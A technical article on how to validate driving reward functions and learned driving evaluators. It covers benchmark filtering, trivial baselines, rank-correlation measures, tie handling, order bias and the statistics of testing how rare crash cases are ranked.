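| Total | 1,166 | 862 | 304 |

The recorded drive had won every removed pair, but a filter for ambiguity should also have removed at least a few pairs that it had not won. The number 304 is exactly the count of progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the recorded drive, and 608 is the count of lane-and-progress pairs in which the annotator had done so. The simplest explanation is that the filter removed every progress-only pair that the slower drive had won, and nothing else.

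If that is right, the faster drive wins all 199 remaining progress-only pairs. A rule that picks the faster drive in those pairs and the recorded drive in the rest would get 807 of 862 right (93.6%), well above DriveJudge's score. Testing on the progress-only pairs could also no longer reveal an evaluator that always favours more progress.

Removing the 304 pairs accounts for nearly all of the rise in EPDMS's agreement from 41.4% to 56.5%. EPDMS got about 483 pairs right in the full set. If it was wrong on all 304 removed pairs, those 483 make up 56.0% of the smaller set. The reported 56.5% corresponds to 487 pairs, so something else must have changed the result on at least four.

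Tie handling could be the reason, but a small difference in the EPDMS code or the labels is at least as likely. Song and colleagues take the drive with the higher EPDMS as the preferred one, which leaves ties undefined. Counting a tie as half right would raise the agreement score a little, but ties are rare under their selection rules because the progress-only pairs can't tie and the others tie only if the gap in progress is exactly 0.4.

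The published accuracies also suggest that the removed labels weren't random. DriveCritic got about 886 pairs right in the full set and 658 in the smaller one, so it must have matched the annotator on roughly 228 of the 304 removed pairs, or 75%, about the same rate as on the rest. Accuracy alone can't show whether it learned why the annotator favoured caution in those scenes or just that the slower drive often wins.

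DriveJudge's team also filtered the training pairs, from 4,564 to 3,597. If this removed the same kind of pair as the test filtering did, DriveJudge trained on labels that follow the test's pattern, while DriveCritic's original training set followed a different one. This may account for part of DriveJudge's 6.5-point lead.

### When most driving is acceptable

The main test of DriveJudge uses its team's own labels of reasonable and unreasonable driving. A program that always answers "reasonable" would match 84.7% of the labels in the dataset. For training, the team used the human labels to switch off rules that penalized reasonable driving, and the resulting scores matched the labels 93.8% of the time. A method that has used the labels therefore beats a constant answer by only about nine percentage points in accuracy.

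The team relies mainly on AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which avoids this problem. AUC is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen reasonable window higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counted as half. This is the same as pairwise accuracy on pairs with different labels. An evaluator that gives every window the same score gets 50%, however common failures are.

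| Evaluator | AUC |
|---|---|
| Untrained vision-language model, scoring directly | 50.1% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% |
| Simple classifier on image features | 58.4% |
| Trained vision-language model, scoring directly | 68.7% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.9% |

The first row is the accuracy of a coin toss. The classifier is the more useful baseline, because the two windows in a pair usually come from different scenes. An evaluator could therefore gain some accuracy by learning which kinds of road tend to produce bad driving, without judging the driving itself. A simple classifier could learn much of this from the images, but it reaches only 58.4%, so DriveJudge is probably doing more than recognizing the kind of road.

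EPDMS again starts at a disadvantage because of how the team selected the driving. The AUC also doesn't test whether DriveJudge can rank two drives through the same scene.

### Crash videos

A reward computed from video has to be compared with a different trivial rule. In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated CARLA drives, including altered versions in which the car goes the wrong way or fails to brake. They then applied it to YouTube driving videos and compared it with two earlier models that derive a reward from video prediction.

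| Model | Expert driving | Near-crash | Crash | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELACS | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Vista | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| VIPER | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.20 |

The first three numeric columns are average scores. RELACS separates the groups clearly, while Vista and VIPER barely do. Çakar and colleagues say that likelihood-based rewards tend to fail in uncertain situations because a scene that is hard to predict isn't necessarily dangerous.

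The averages don't show how much the groups overlap. Tau does, but 0.55 is hard to interpret because videos with the same label tie. Çakar and colleagues also don't report which version of tau they used or how many videos they had. If the three groups were equal in size, even a perfect reward would reach a tau-a of only 0.67 or a tau-b of 0.82. RELACS would then order 91% of the pairs from different groups correctly if 0.55 is tau-a, and 84% if it is tau-b.

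Vista and VIPER are easy baselines to beat, since neither is far above chance. The score could also partly reflect visual differences between crash and expert videos, for example if the crash videos come from cheaper cameras or carry captions. To check, a tester could score only the opening seconds, before anything goes wrong. If the crash videos already score lower there, part of the 0.55 comes from how the footage looks, although some drivers may have been driving badly from the start.

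The simulated test is less exposed to this problem because every video comes from the same simulator. On this test, RELACS had a tau of 0.62, against 0.05 for Vista and 0.08 for VIPER. RELACS's average score rose steadily from 0.37 for the worst drives to 0.99 for the best, which is good evidence that it measures something about the driving, at least in CARLA.

### One attribute at a time

*DriveReward* checks its reward model separately on each part of the score, using 5,000 samples. The labels come from rules and a larger vision-language model, Qwen3.5, rather than human rankings.

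| Attribute | Result | A simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions | 80.6% correct | Share of plans without a collision |
| Stays on drivable area | 81.2% correct | Share of plans that stay on it |
| Follows the route command | 99.9% correct | About 70%, if the test set resembles the training data |
| Obeys traffic law | 97.6% correct | Share of legal plans, which is high |
| Progress, from 0 to 1 | Average error 0.23 | 0.25, if progress is spread evenly |

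Scoring each attribute separately makes faults easier to find. A developer who sees 80.6% for collisions and 99.9% for route commands knows to work on collisions, whereas a single tau would hide the difference. But each attribute needs its own baseline, and *DriveReward* doesn't report what a constant answer would score on any of them.

The 97.6% score for legality is the clearest example. Few plans in the dataset run a red light or cross a solid line. If 3% of the test plans break these rules, a program that calls every plan legal scores 97% and misses every violation. The share of violations that the model detects would be far more informative.

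The model's average error of 0.23 on progress may be no better than a constant guess would achieve. If true progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an average error of 0.25, which is barely worse. If most plans are close to full progress, always guessing a value near 1 could beat the model. Route commands may be too easy for their scores to distinguish between models. A version of the model trained without written reasoning scored 100% on route commands but dropped to 71.3% on collisions.

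Good accuracy on each attribute doesn't guarantee a good ranking. If the errors for collisions and drivable area were independent, the model would get both attributes right on about 65% of plans, but it would do so for both plans in a pair only 43% of the time. Some of those errors wouldn't change the order, but they evidently mattered in a *DriveReward* test where the model had to choose the best of four plans from another planner. The planner alone scored 90.3 on PDMS, a predecessor of EPDMS, and a perfect choice among the four would have scored 93.0. Choosing with the reward model scored 90.5, less than a tenth of the possible gain.

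### A second expert on the same pairs

None of these baselines shows how high a score could go. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. DriveCritic's 76.0% would be close to human performance if a second experienced driver matched their annotator on 77% of the pairs, but well short of it if that driver matched on 95%. The median annotator in the Reasonable Crowd study matched 84.1% of the consensus labels, but on different pairs, so that figure can't replace the missing measurement.

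GPT-5, given instructions distilled from the annotator's guideline, matched 82% of the labels in the progress-only pairs, where always choosing the slower drive matches 60.4%. This suggests that much of the annotator's judgement could be written down. However, the annotator had refined the guideline while labelling the test set, so the 82% partly measures how well the guideline describes those particular labels. A second expert given the same guideline would also agree with the annotator more often than one working without it. The tester should say whether the second expert had the guideline, and ideally test both ways.

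The second expert only needs to judge a sample of the pairs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which concerns software agents, two annotators independently judged a sample from every type of task, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa was above 0.7 for each type, which means agreement on more than 85% of pairs if the two answers are equally common. For driving, a sample of 300 pairs would estimate an agreement rate near 85% to within about four points. The sample should include enough rare and disputed cases to report them separately.

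What raters see can limit their agreement. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated activations of automatic emergency braking, and all three agreed on just over two-thirds of them. They saw only overhead replays that showed vehicles as boxes, and the paper suggests that camera footage might have increased their agreement. A reward that uses camera images could in principle do better than such raters, in which case some of its disagreements with them would not be errors.

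### Swapping the two drives

An evaluator that compares two drives directly may change its preference when they are presented in the opposite order. Order doesn't affect a reward function that computes each return separately, nor does it affect EPDMS. DriveCritic can be affected, so Song and colleagues ran every test pair in both orders.

| Evaluator | Correct, first order | Correct, swapped | Same verdict | Correct in both |
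|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 64.8% | 61.3% | 55.8% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 48.0% | 48.7% | 74.9% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, partly trained | 64.5% | 64.9% | 78.0% | 54% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.5% | 81.8% | 67% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. When a verdict changes, exactly one of the two answers is correct, so the sum of the two accuracies counts each changed pair once and each pair that is correct in both orders twice. Subtracting the share of changed verdicts and halving the result gives the share correct in both orders, which for DriveCritic is (76.0 + 76.5 − 18.2)/2, or about 67%. Swapping the order of the drives changes DriveCritic's accuracy by only half a percentage point but changes 18.2% of its verdicts. The image classifier keeps its verdict only slightly more often than it would if it chose by coin toss.

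Similar problems appear outside driving. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models on choosing between two summaries, and swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), all five models comparing images were biased towards whichever image came first. One model picked the image people preferred in 86.6% of cases when that image came first and in 45.1% when it came second. Combining its answers from both orders raised its accuracy from 65.8%, for a single question in random order, to 70.1%. This also helped three of the other models, but not the one with the smallest bias.

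*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses a stricter procedure that would suit driving as well. A language model judges each pair in both orders, and a winner counts only if it wins both times. The remaining pairs go on a separate list, because averaging the two answers would hide that the model can't settle them. The two judgements of a pair also count as one observation. Treating DriveCritic's 1,166 pairs as 2,332 would shrink the margin of error from 2.5 points to 1.7 without adding any new pairs.

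By that procedure, DriveCritic is right on 67% of the pairs, wrong on 15% and undecided on 18%. Counting the undecided pairs as half right brings its accuracy back to 76%, and leaving them out raises it to 82%.

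## Handling tied outcomes

Undecided pairs also arise when a tester compares a reward function with an expert ranking, where "tie" can mean four different things.

| What happened | Example | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| The expert holds the outcomes equal | A cancelled trip seems exactly as bad as a mild near-miss | Record a tie, and treat a large gap in return as a disagreement |
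| The expert can't compare the outcomes | One drive delays an ambulance, the other frightens a cyclist | Leave the pair out of the score and report it |
| The expert can't see the difference | Two cars pass a cyclist at 1.5 and 1.6 metres | Record a tie, but accept a small gap in return |
| The reward's formula gives equal returns | Every crash costs the same | Count a failure wherever the expert has an order |

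The tester can check whether an expert has missed a difference by exaggerating it. If the expert rates passes at 1.5 and 1.6 metres as equal but prefers 2.5 metres to 1.5, passing distance matters to them and the 0.1-metre difference was too small to notice.

Small differences like these can add up to a contradiction. The expert may call 1.5 and 1.6 metres equal, then 1.6 and 1.7, and so on up to 2.5, yet clearly prefer 2.5 to 1.5. No set of returns can match all of those answers, because the chain of ties would make the first and last returns equal. Muslimani and colleagues assume transitive preferences, which rule out such chains, but real raters will produce them if the test set contains many near-identical drives.

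### One ranking, six scores

In this example, the experts rank a safe arrival first, an idle car and a near-miss equal second, a minor crash fourth and a severe crash last. The reward function gives the safe arrival 10, the idle car 0, the near-miss 9.5 and each crash −5. It orders eight of the ten pairs of outcomes as the experts do and reverses none. The other two pairs are the idle car and the near-miss, which only the experts tie, and the two crashes, which only the reward function ties.

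Tau-a and tau-b, the version behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), both lose something for these ties. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores them. It is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by their sum:

$$\gamma_{GK} = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, a paper on evaluating machine translation, proposed another measure, which gives credit when both sides tie a pair:

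$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{P + T}{N}$$

where $T$ is the number of pairs that tie on both sides and $N$ is the number of all pairs.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 8/√(9 × 9) | 0.89 |
| Gamma | 8/8 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy on pairs the experts ordered, reward ties wrong | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy on pairs the experts ordered, reward ties half right | 8.5/9 | 0.94 |
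| Accuracy with credit for shared ties | (8 + 0)/10 | 0.80 |

Gamma is 1.00 even though the reward function scores a minor crash and a severe one the same. If a developer fixes that by lowering the severe crash's reward to −10, tau-a rises to 0.90 and tau-b to 0.95, but gamma stays at 1.00, so a tester who relied on it would miss both the fault and the fix. The name of the statistic in a paper doesn't always show which formula was used, because one of the versions of Kendall's tau that Deutsch and colleagues list from translation research has the same formula as gamma.

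### When the score is undefined

A reward that gives all five outcomes the same return has no concordant or discordant pairs. The nine pairs that the experts ordered tie only under the reward, and the remaining pair ties on both sides, so

$$\tau_b = \frac{0-0}{\sqrt{(0+0+9)(0+0+0)}} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Gamma is also undefined, while tau-a is 0 and accuracy with credit for shared ties is 0.10.

Undefined tau-b values matter most when a tester computes tau-b for each scene and averages the results, because software often skips them. Suppose a reward function has a tau-b of 0.9 on six scenes and 0.1 on four harder ones, for an average of 0.58. If it gave every drive in each hard scene the same return, tau-b would be undefined for those scenes, and skipping them would raise the average to 0.90. Deutsch and colleagues warn that someone could game an evaluation this way. It can also happen by accident,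 if every drive in a difficult scene breaks a rule that sets its return to zero. Counting undefined scenes as 0 removes the advantage and would make the average in the example 0.54. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) does this with a related measure.

### Ties built into driving scores

*Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that in EPDMS and its predecessor PDMS, a zero on any one penalty term makes the whole score zero. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced PDMS, gives a zero for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and for leaving the drivable area. A plan that puts a wheel over the edge of the road to avoid a pedestrian therefore ties with a plan that hits the pedestrian. A plan that hits a static object only has its score halved, so it can rank above both.

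Xu and colleagues criticize PDMS for this, since a car may reasonably drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency. The filter that Cao and colleagues added to EPDMS helps only if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule.

These ties are easy to overlook in a summary statistic. If 8 of 20 drives score zero, 28 of the 190 pairs are tied. If experts rank all 20 drives without ties and the reward function orders every other pair correctly, tau-a is 0.85, tau-b is 0.92 and gamma is 1.00. Yet the 28 tied pairs include every comparison between two drives with hard violations, where an expert's judgement about severity matters most.

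Waymo's Rater Feedback Score produces ties in a different way. It grades a five-second plan by its distance from the three trajectories that Waymo's raters scored from 0 to 10 in the same scene. At time $t$, the plan earns

$$S(t) = \max_i \; s_i \times 0.1^{\,\max\left(\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right)}$$

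and the final score is

$$\text{RFS} = \max\left(4,\; \frac{S(3) + S(5)}{2}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the raters' score for trajectory $i$, and $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's lengthwise and sideways distances from that trajectory. The thresholds $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ define a "trust region" around the trajectory. They are 4 metres and 1 metre at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. Both shrink at low speed, and are halved when the rated trajectory starts below 1.4 m/s.

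A plan inside the region around a rated trajectory gets that trajectory's full score. When the region is at full size, a plan that stops three metres before a crosswalk line and one that stops three metres past it would both get the full score of a rated trajectory that stops on the line. Outside the region, the score falls quickly. If the only trajectory nearby is rated 10, a plan reaches the floor of 4 once it is 40% beyond the threshold at both three and five seconds, or about 1.4 and 2.5 metres to the side of the trajectory, respectively.

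Every plan further away than that gets the floor score of 4. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the raters' trajectories all turn left and the plan turns right. In another, the plan drives fast between a trajectory that keeps its lane and one that changes lanes. Both get 4, as would a sensible plan that the raters didn't score. The score means only that nobody rated anything similar, so plans tied at 4 aren't necessarily equally bad.

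Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for its public challenge, states the rule differently. There, the plan takes the score of the closest rated trajectory instead of the highest score available, and the floor applies only to plans outside every trust region. A plan that closely follows a trajectory rated 2 therefore gets 2, less than the 4 given to a plan outside every trust region. Both plans get 4 under the paper's formula. Anyone who computes agreement with this score should say which version their code follows.

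Ties also weaken training. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on the Rater Feedback Score. Their method samples a group of plans for each scene and compares each plan's score with the group's average. If all the plans score the same, none beats the average and the planner learns nothing from the scene. This was a risk because ordinary sampling produced many versions of one manoeuvre. The team instead sampled two plans for each of eight intentions, such as turning left or braking, and the planner's score on held-out scenes rose from about 7.7 to 8.2.

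Lu and colleagues also changed the score for training. The original score checks a plan's position at only two moments, so a plan that swerves between them can tie with a smooth one. Their version checks the position every second. It also replaces the maximum over rated trajectories with a weighted average, so that a plan can't score well just by matching whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to follow.

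### Tolerance bands

A reward learned by a neural network almost never gives two drives exactly the same return, because the network's outputs have many decimal places. Any tie the experts report therefore counts against the reward.

Ties in the expert rankings can greatly lower the score of a reward that never ties. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), which studied automatic scores for text written by language models, found that human ratings tied in 55.7% of pairs on average. If driving experts tied as often, a reward that ordered all the other pairs correctly but never tied would have a tau-b of only 0.67. If accuracy counted a tied pair as correct only when the reward also tied it, this reward would score 44.3%, while one that gave every drive the same return would score 55.7%.

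The usual remedy is to treat two returns as equal if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. Even a hand-written reward needs a tolerance, though a very small one, because computers round. For example, adding 0.1 ten times in standard floating-point arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999, which wouldn't tie with 1 without a tolerance.

A wider band can increase one reward's agreement with the expert ranking and reduce another's. The table compares the reward from the worked example with a learned one that assigns 10, 4.1, 4.3, −5 and −5.5 to the same five outcomes.

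| Band width | Example reward: acc_eq | Example reward: tau-b | Learned reward: acc_eq | Learned reward: tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

For the learned reward, a band of 0.3 ties the idle car with the near-miss, as the experts do, and changes no other comparison. A band of 0.6 also ties the two crashes, which is wrong. No width improves the example reward, because tying the idle car with the near-miss would take a band of 9.5, which would also tie the near-miss with the safe arrival and the idle car with both crashes. The example reward's gap between the idle car and the near-miss is therefore a real disagreement with the experts.

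Deutsch and colleagues choose the width automatically with a procedure they call tie calibration. The program tries every width at which some pair would change from ordered to tied, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, counting shared ties as correct. For the learned reward, any width from 0.2 up to just below 0.5 gives the highest accuracy. Tie calibration makes it fairer to compare a reward that often ties with one that never does.

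Calibrating the tie width on the test pairs slightly inflates the score, since the width is then fitted to the answers. The team also found that a width chosen on one dataset may not suit another. For a driving check, it makes sense to calibrate the width on separate scenes from the same source and then keep it fixed. Each reward function needs its own width, since doubling every return doubles the width needed for the same result.

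Treating returns within a set band as tied can produce the same contradictory chains as raters do. With a band of 1, a return of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other. Standard rank correlation software requires a single list of ranks from each side, so the tester has to count the pairs directly. Rounding the returns avoids the chains but creates arbitrary boundaries. For example, rounding to whole numbers ties 1.6 with 2.4 but not with 1.4, which is closer.

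The main danger in a driving check is that ordinary drives outnumber crashes. If experts call 100 pairs of ordinary drives equal, and the reward separates them by up to 3 points, calibration will favour a tie band of about 3 points. That band would also tie a minor and a severe crash that are 2 points apart, but this error would affect only a few pairs.

Dilanni and Deutsch make a similar criticism of this accuracy measure in translation. They built artificial evaluators that each detected one type of error perfectly. The evaluators' accuracies correlated much more with how common each error type was (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily human annotators penalized it (0.30). Dilanni and Deutsch's alternative correlates the sizes of the differences within each text, and it reversed the pattern, with 0.40 for frequency and 0.74 for severity. However, it needs ratings as well as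 rankings, and a single extreme score can distort it. This is a problem when one crash penalty can be far larger than every other number in the set.

### Preference models that allow ties

The Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in returns into a probability of preference, has no place for the answer "equal". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions that add one. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, gives

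$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + \nu e^{G(B)}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{G(A)}e^{G(B)}}{(e^{G(A)} + \nu e^{G(B)})(e^{G(B)} + \nu e^{G(A)})}$$

where $\sim$ means "ties with" and $\nu \geq 1$ controls how common ties are. The Davidson model, from 1970, gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{G(A)}e^{G(B)}}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{e^{G(A)}e^{G(B)}}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)} + 2\nu\sqrt{e^{G(A)}e^{G(B)}}}$$

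with $\nu \geq 0$. The smallest value of $\nu$ turns either model back into Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and 1 in the Davidson model, so that two equally good items tie half the time.

| Lead in return | Bradley-Terry: win | Rao-Kupper: win | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: win | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
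| 1 | 73% | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 11% | 67% | 30% |

Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold, so their model suits ties between drives that are too similar to tell apart. The threshold is $\ln \nu$, or 1.1 when $\nu$ is 3, and when one drive leads by that much, a rater names it the better one half the time. A tester who fits the model to the experts' answers could use the threshold as a tolerance band, provided the returns are on the same scale. The band's width would then reflect what raters can perceive instead of what gives the reward the best score.

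Davidson started from a different requirement, that allowing ties shouldn't change the ratio of wins to losses. The choice of method affects the fitted reward. Suppose 100 raters compare two drives, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call them equal. Dropping the ties puts A's reward ahead by $\ln(30/10)$, or 1.10. Counting each tie as half a vote for each drive, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41. Rao-Kupper gives 0.67. Davidson gives 1.10 for this pair alone, but when many pairs share one tie parameter $\nu$, a pair that ties unusually often gets a smaller gap than its wins and losses alone would give.

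*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) similarly applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to human preferences. None of these models can represent the answer "cannot compare". If the tester enters those answers as ties, fitting will pull the two drives' returns together, even though the expert never said the drives were equally good.

### Keeping or dropping tied pairs

There is a practical case for dropping ties in training. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of the language models Llama 3 and Qwen2 trained on pairs with a clear winner and discarded closely matched ones. When the team added closely matched pairs with a nominal winner to standard preference training, translations and summaries got worse. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used the extended models, quality didn't suffer. An automatic score or a trained model identified these pairs as close in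 quality, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with pairs that people call equal.

Dropping ties can also be reasonable when validating a reward function. An "equal" answer may come from a tired rater or an unclear video, and a continuous reward can't match it without a tolerance band. Forcing a choice is worse, because it records ties as arbitrary wins. Ma and colleagues used a model to judge their racing clips and didn't let it answer "equal". If 20% of the pairs were really ties and the judge picked a winner at random for those, even a perfect reward would match only about 90% of the labels.

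An expert's tie can expose a fault in the reward function that no other pair shows. In the worked example, the reward function values a near-miss almost as highly as a safe arrival. This is consistent with every pair the experts ordered, and only the tie with the idle car contradicts it. DriveJudge dropped 304 pairs, which may have hidden a similar fault.

The tester should never drop a pair that the reward ties but the experts rank differently. A reward that scores a minor crash and a severe one equally has failed on that pair, whatever the reason. For pairs the experts rank as equal, a fair compromise is to leave them out of the accuracy figure and report the difference in their rewards separately. In the example, the difference between the idle car and the near-miss is 9.5, or 95% of the difference between the idle car and a safe arrival.

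A report on the check should therefore give the counts behind the score: pairs where the experts and the reward agree, pairs where they disagree, ties only for the experts, ties only under the reward, ties on both sides, and pairs the experts couldn't compare. For the worked example, these are 8, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a reader can compute every measure in the first table of scores from them. The report should also state which version of tau it uses, give the width of any tolerance band and the data used to choose it, and explain how the average treats scenes where the score is undefined. Finally, it should list the outcomes in each pair that ties only under the reward, because the count alone can hide a serious error, such as scoring a minor crash and a severe crash both at −5.

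## Testing how a reward treats rare crashes

A reward function can agree closely with an expert ranking and still handle crashes badly. So few of the compared pairs involve a crash that ranking all of them backwards hardly lowers the agreement score. Even perfect agreement doesn't show whether the crash penalty is large enough.

### Ten pairs in a thousand

Suppose a test set of 1,000 pairs includes ten that compare a crash with a car that stays parked. Reward A wrongly ranks the crash higher in all ten but orders the other 990 pairs correctly. Its accuracy is 99%, and with no ties its tau is (990 − 10)/1,000 = 0.98. Reward B orders those ten correctly but misorders 20 pairs of ordinary drives that differ only in how smoothly the car brakes. Its accuracy is 98% and its tau is 0.96, so a tester who goes by the overall score will choose A.

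Reporting the results by type of pair exposes the problem.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Reward A correct | Reward B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary drives | 940 | 100% | 97.9% |
| Near-miss and safe arrival | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Crash and safe arrival | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Crash and parked car | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 99% | 98% |

Each row should cover a narrow set of pairs. A single row for all pairs that include a crash would give A 20 out of 30, which looks mediocre and hides that A makes the same dangerous mistake every time. A crash and a safe arrival are easy to order, and even CARLA's reward orders them correctly.

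### Pairs that must pass

Knox and colleagues point out that a reward is flawed if it ranks two drives in the opposite order from the experts, and that the flaw is serious if the experts strongly prefer one of the drives. A tester can therefore list in advance the pairs where the whole panel strongly prefers the same drive, such as staying parked over hitting a pedestrian, and reject any reward that reverses or ties one of them, even if its overall score is high.

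The tester also has to fix the number of these pairs in advance, because a longer list is harder to pass and a developer who wants to pass has a reason to prefer a short one. A learned reward that misorders one crash pair in 1,000 has a 94% chance of passing 60 independent pairs but only a 5% chance of passing 3,000.

### Severity weights

A less drastic option is to let serious pairs count for more. If $c_i$ is 1 when the reward orders pair $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of the pair, then

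$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The next table gives the crash-and-parked pairs different weights and every other pair a weight of 1.

| Weight of each crash-and-parked pair | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.0% | 99.8% |

One objection is that the weights are themselves a value judgement. Reward A scores anywhere from 99% to 9% depending on the weights, and no measurement of driving can determine which score is right.

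Knox and colleagues suggest expressing a reward in currency, which gives its weights a common unit, though setting them still requires judgement. They note that US government agencies use a "value of statistical life" to compare costs with small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. If repairing a dented bumper costs $2,000, a death would count as much as 5,800 dented bumpers. But a single figure doesn't account for who takes the risk and who benefits, and they expect the right balance between passengers, cyclists and other groups to differ by manufacturer and region.

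An unweighted score has the same problem, because it gives every pair a weight of 1. A pass-or-fail pair in effect has an infinite weight, because no improvement elsewhere can make up for failing it. Rating rubrics also contain weights. Under Waymo's printed rule, a trajectory loses only twice as many points for a collision as for needless braking.

The exact weight often doesn't matter. Reward B beats reward A at any weight above 2, and few people would dispute that ranking a crash above a parked car is at least twice as bad as misjudging some braking. Reporting this break-even weight makes sense because readers can more easily agree that the true weight is above 2 than that it is 100.

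### How many crash pairs are enough

In the example, reward B got ten crash-and-parked pairs right out of ten, which is weak evidence. If a reward misorders a share $q$ of such pairs, the chance that $n$ independent pairs show no error is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

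Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a disastrous complication and might take that as proof of safety. They stated the rule for samples of more than 30.

| Crash pairs tested, with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate (95% confidence) |
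|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 60 pairs raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%, and the tester would need 93 pairs with only one error to bring it down to 5%. Adding pairs until the bound looks acceptable isn't legitimate, because it gives the reward several chances to pass.

The panel doesn't have to watch most of the three thousand pairs. Just watching them all would take 33 hours at 20 seconds a clip. Once the panel has agreed that any crash is worse than staying parked, the tester can apply that answer to every simulated crash automatically, which mostly takes computing time. The panel's time is better spent on pairs where the answer depends on details, such as two crashes at different speeds.

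The bound applies only to crashes like those in the sample. If all 3,000 came from one simulated town in daylight, the result is little evidence of how the reward treats crashes on a wet freeway at night. The bound also covers only how often the reward misorders crash pairs, so it can't be used to estimate how often the car would crash.

This kind of sampling is mainly useful for learned rewards, whose errors can vary unpredictably from scene to scene. If the reward is a short hand-written formula, a tester can often use algebra to find exactly when it ranks a crash above a parked car.

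Some statisticians combine the count of errors with a prior belief about the error rate, an approach that *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* develops. An optimistic prior gives a tighter bound from the same pairs, but it would be hard to defend here because seven of the nine published rewards surveyed by Knox and colleagues ranked the crash above the parked car.

### Why 66 pairs are not 66 tests

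The rule of three assumes independent trials, but pairs that share a drive aren't independent. Twelve drives make 66 pairs, and each drive appears in 11 of them, so a reward that gives one crash far too high a return can misorder up to 11 pairs. Correct orderings are linked too. If the experts rank the 12 drives from best to worst and the reward orders each drive correctly against the next one down, those 11 comparisons guarantee that the other 55 are also correct, because returns put all the drives in a single order.

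If the tester treats the 66 pairs as independent and finds no errors, the bound on the error rate is 4.4%. But 12 drives can supply at most six pairs that share no drive, and six correct pairs give a bound of 39%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, since overlapping pairs add some information. For example, if a reward ranks drives at random, 66 pairs from 12 drives measure its accuracy about as precisely as 20 independent pairs would.

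Sixty independent crash pairs therefore need about 60 crashes and 60 parked cars, from 60 different scenes. Comparing 60 crashes with a single parked car requires less data, but if the reward gives that car an unusually low return, many of the pairs can fail for the same reason.

Testers often want several pairs from each scene, such as the same crash at three speeds. They can keep all the pairs but count scenes instead, with a scene passing only if the reward gets every pair in it right. The rule of three then bounds the share of scenes with an error.

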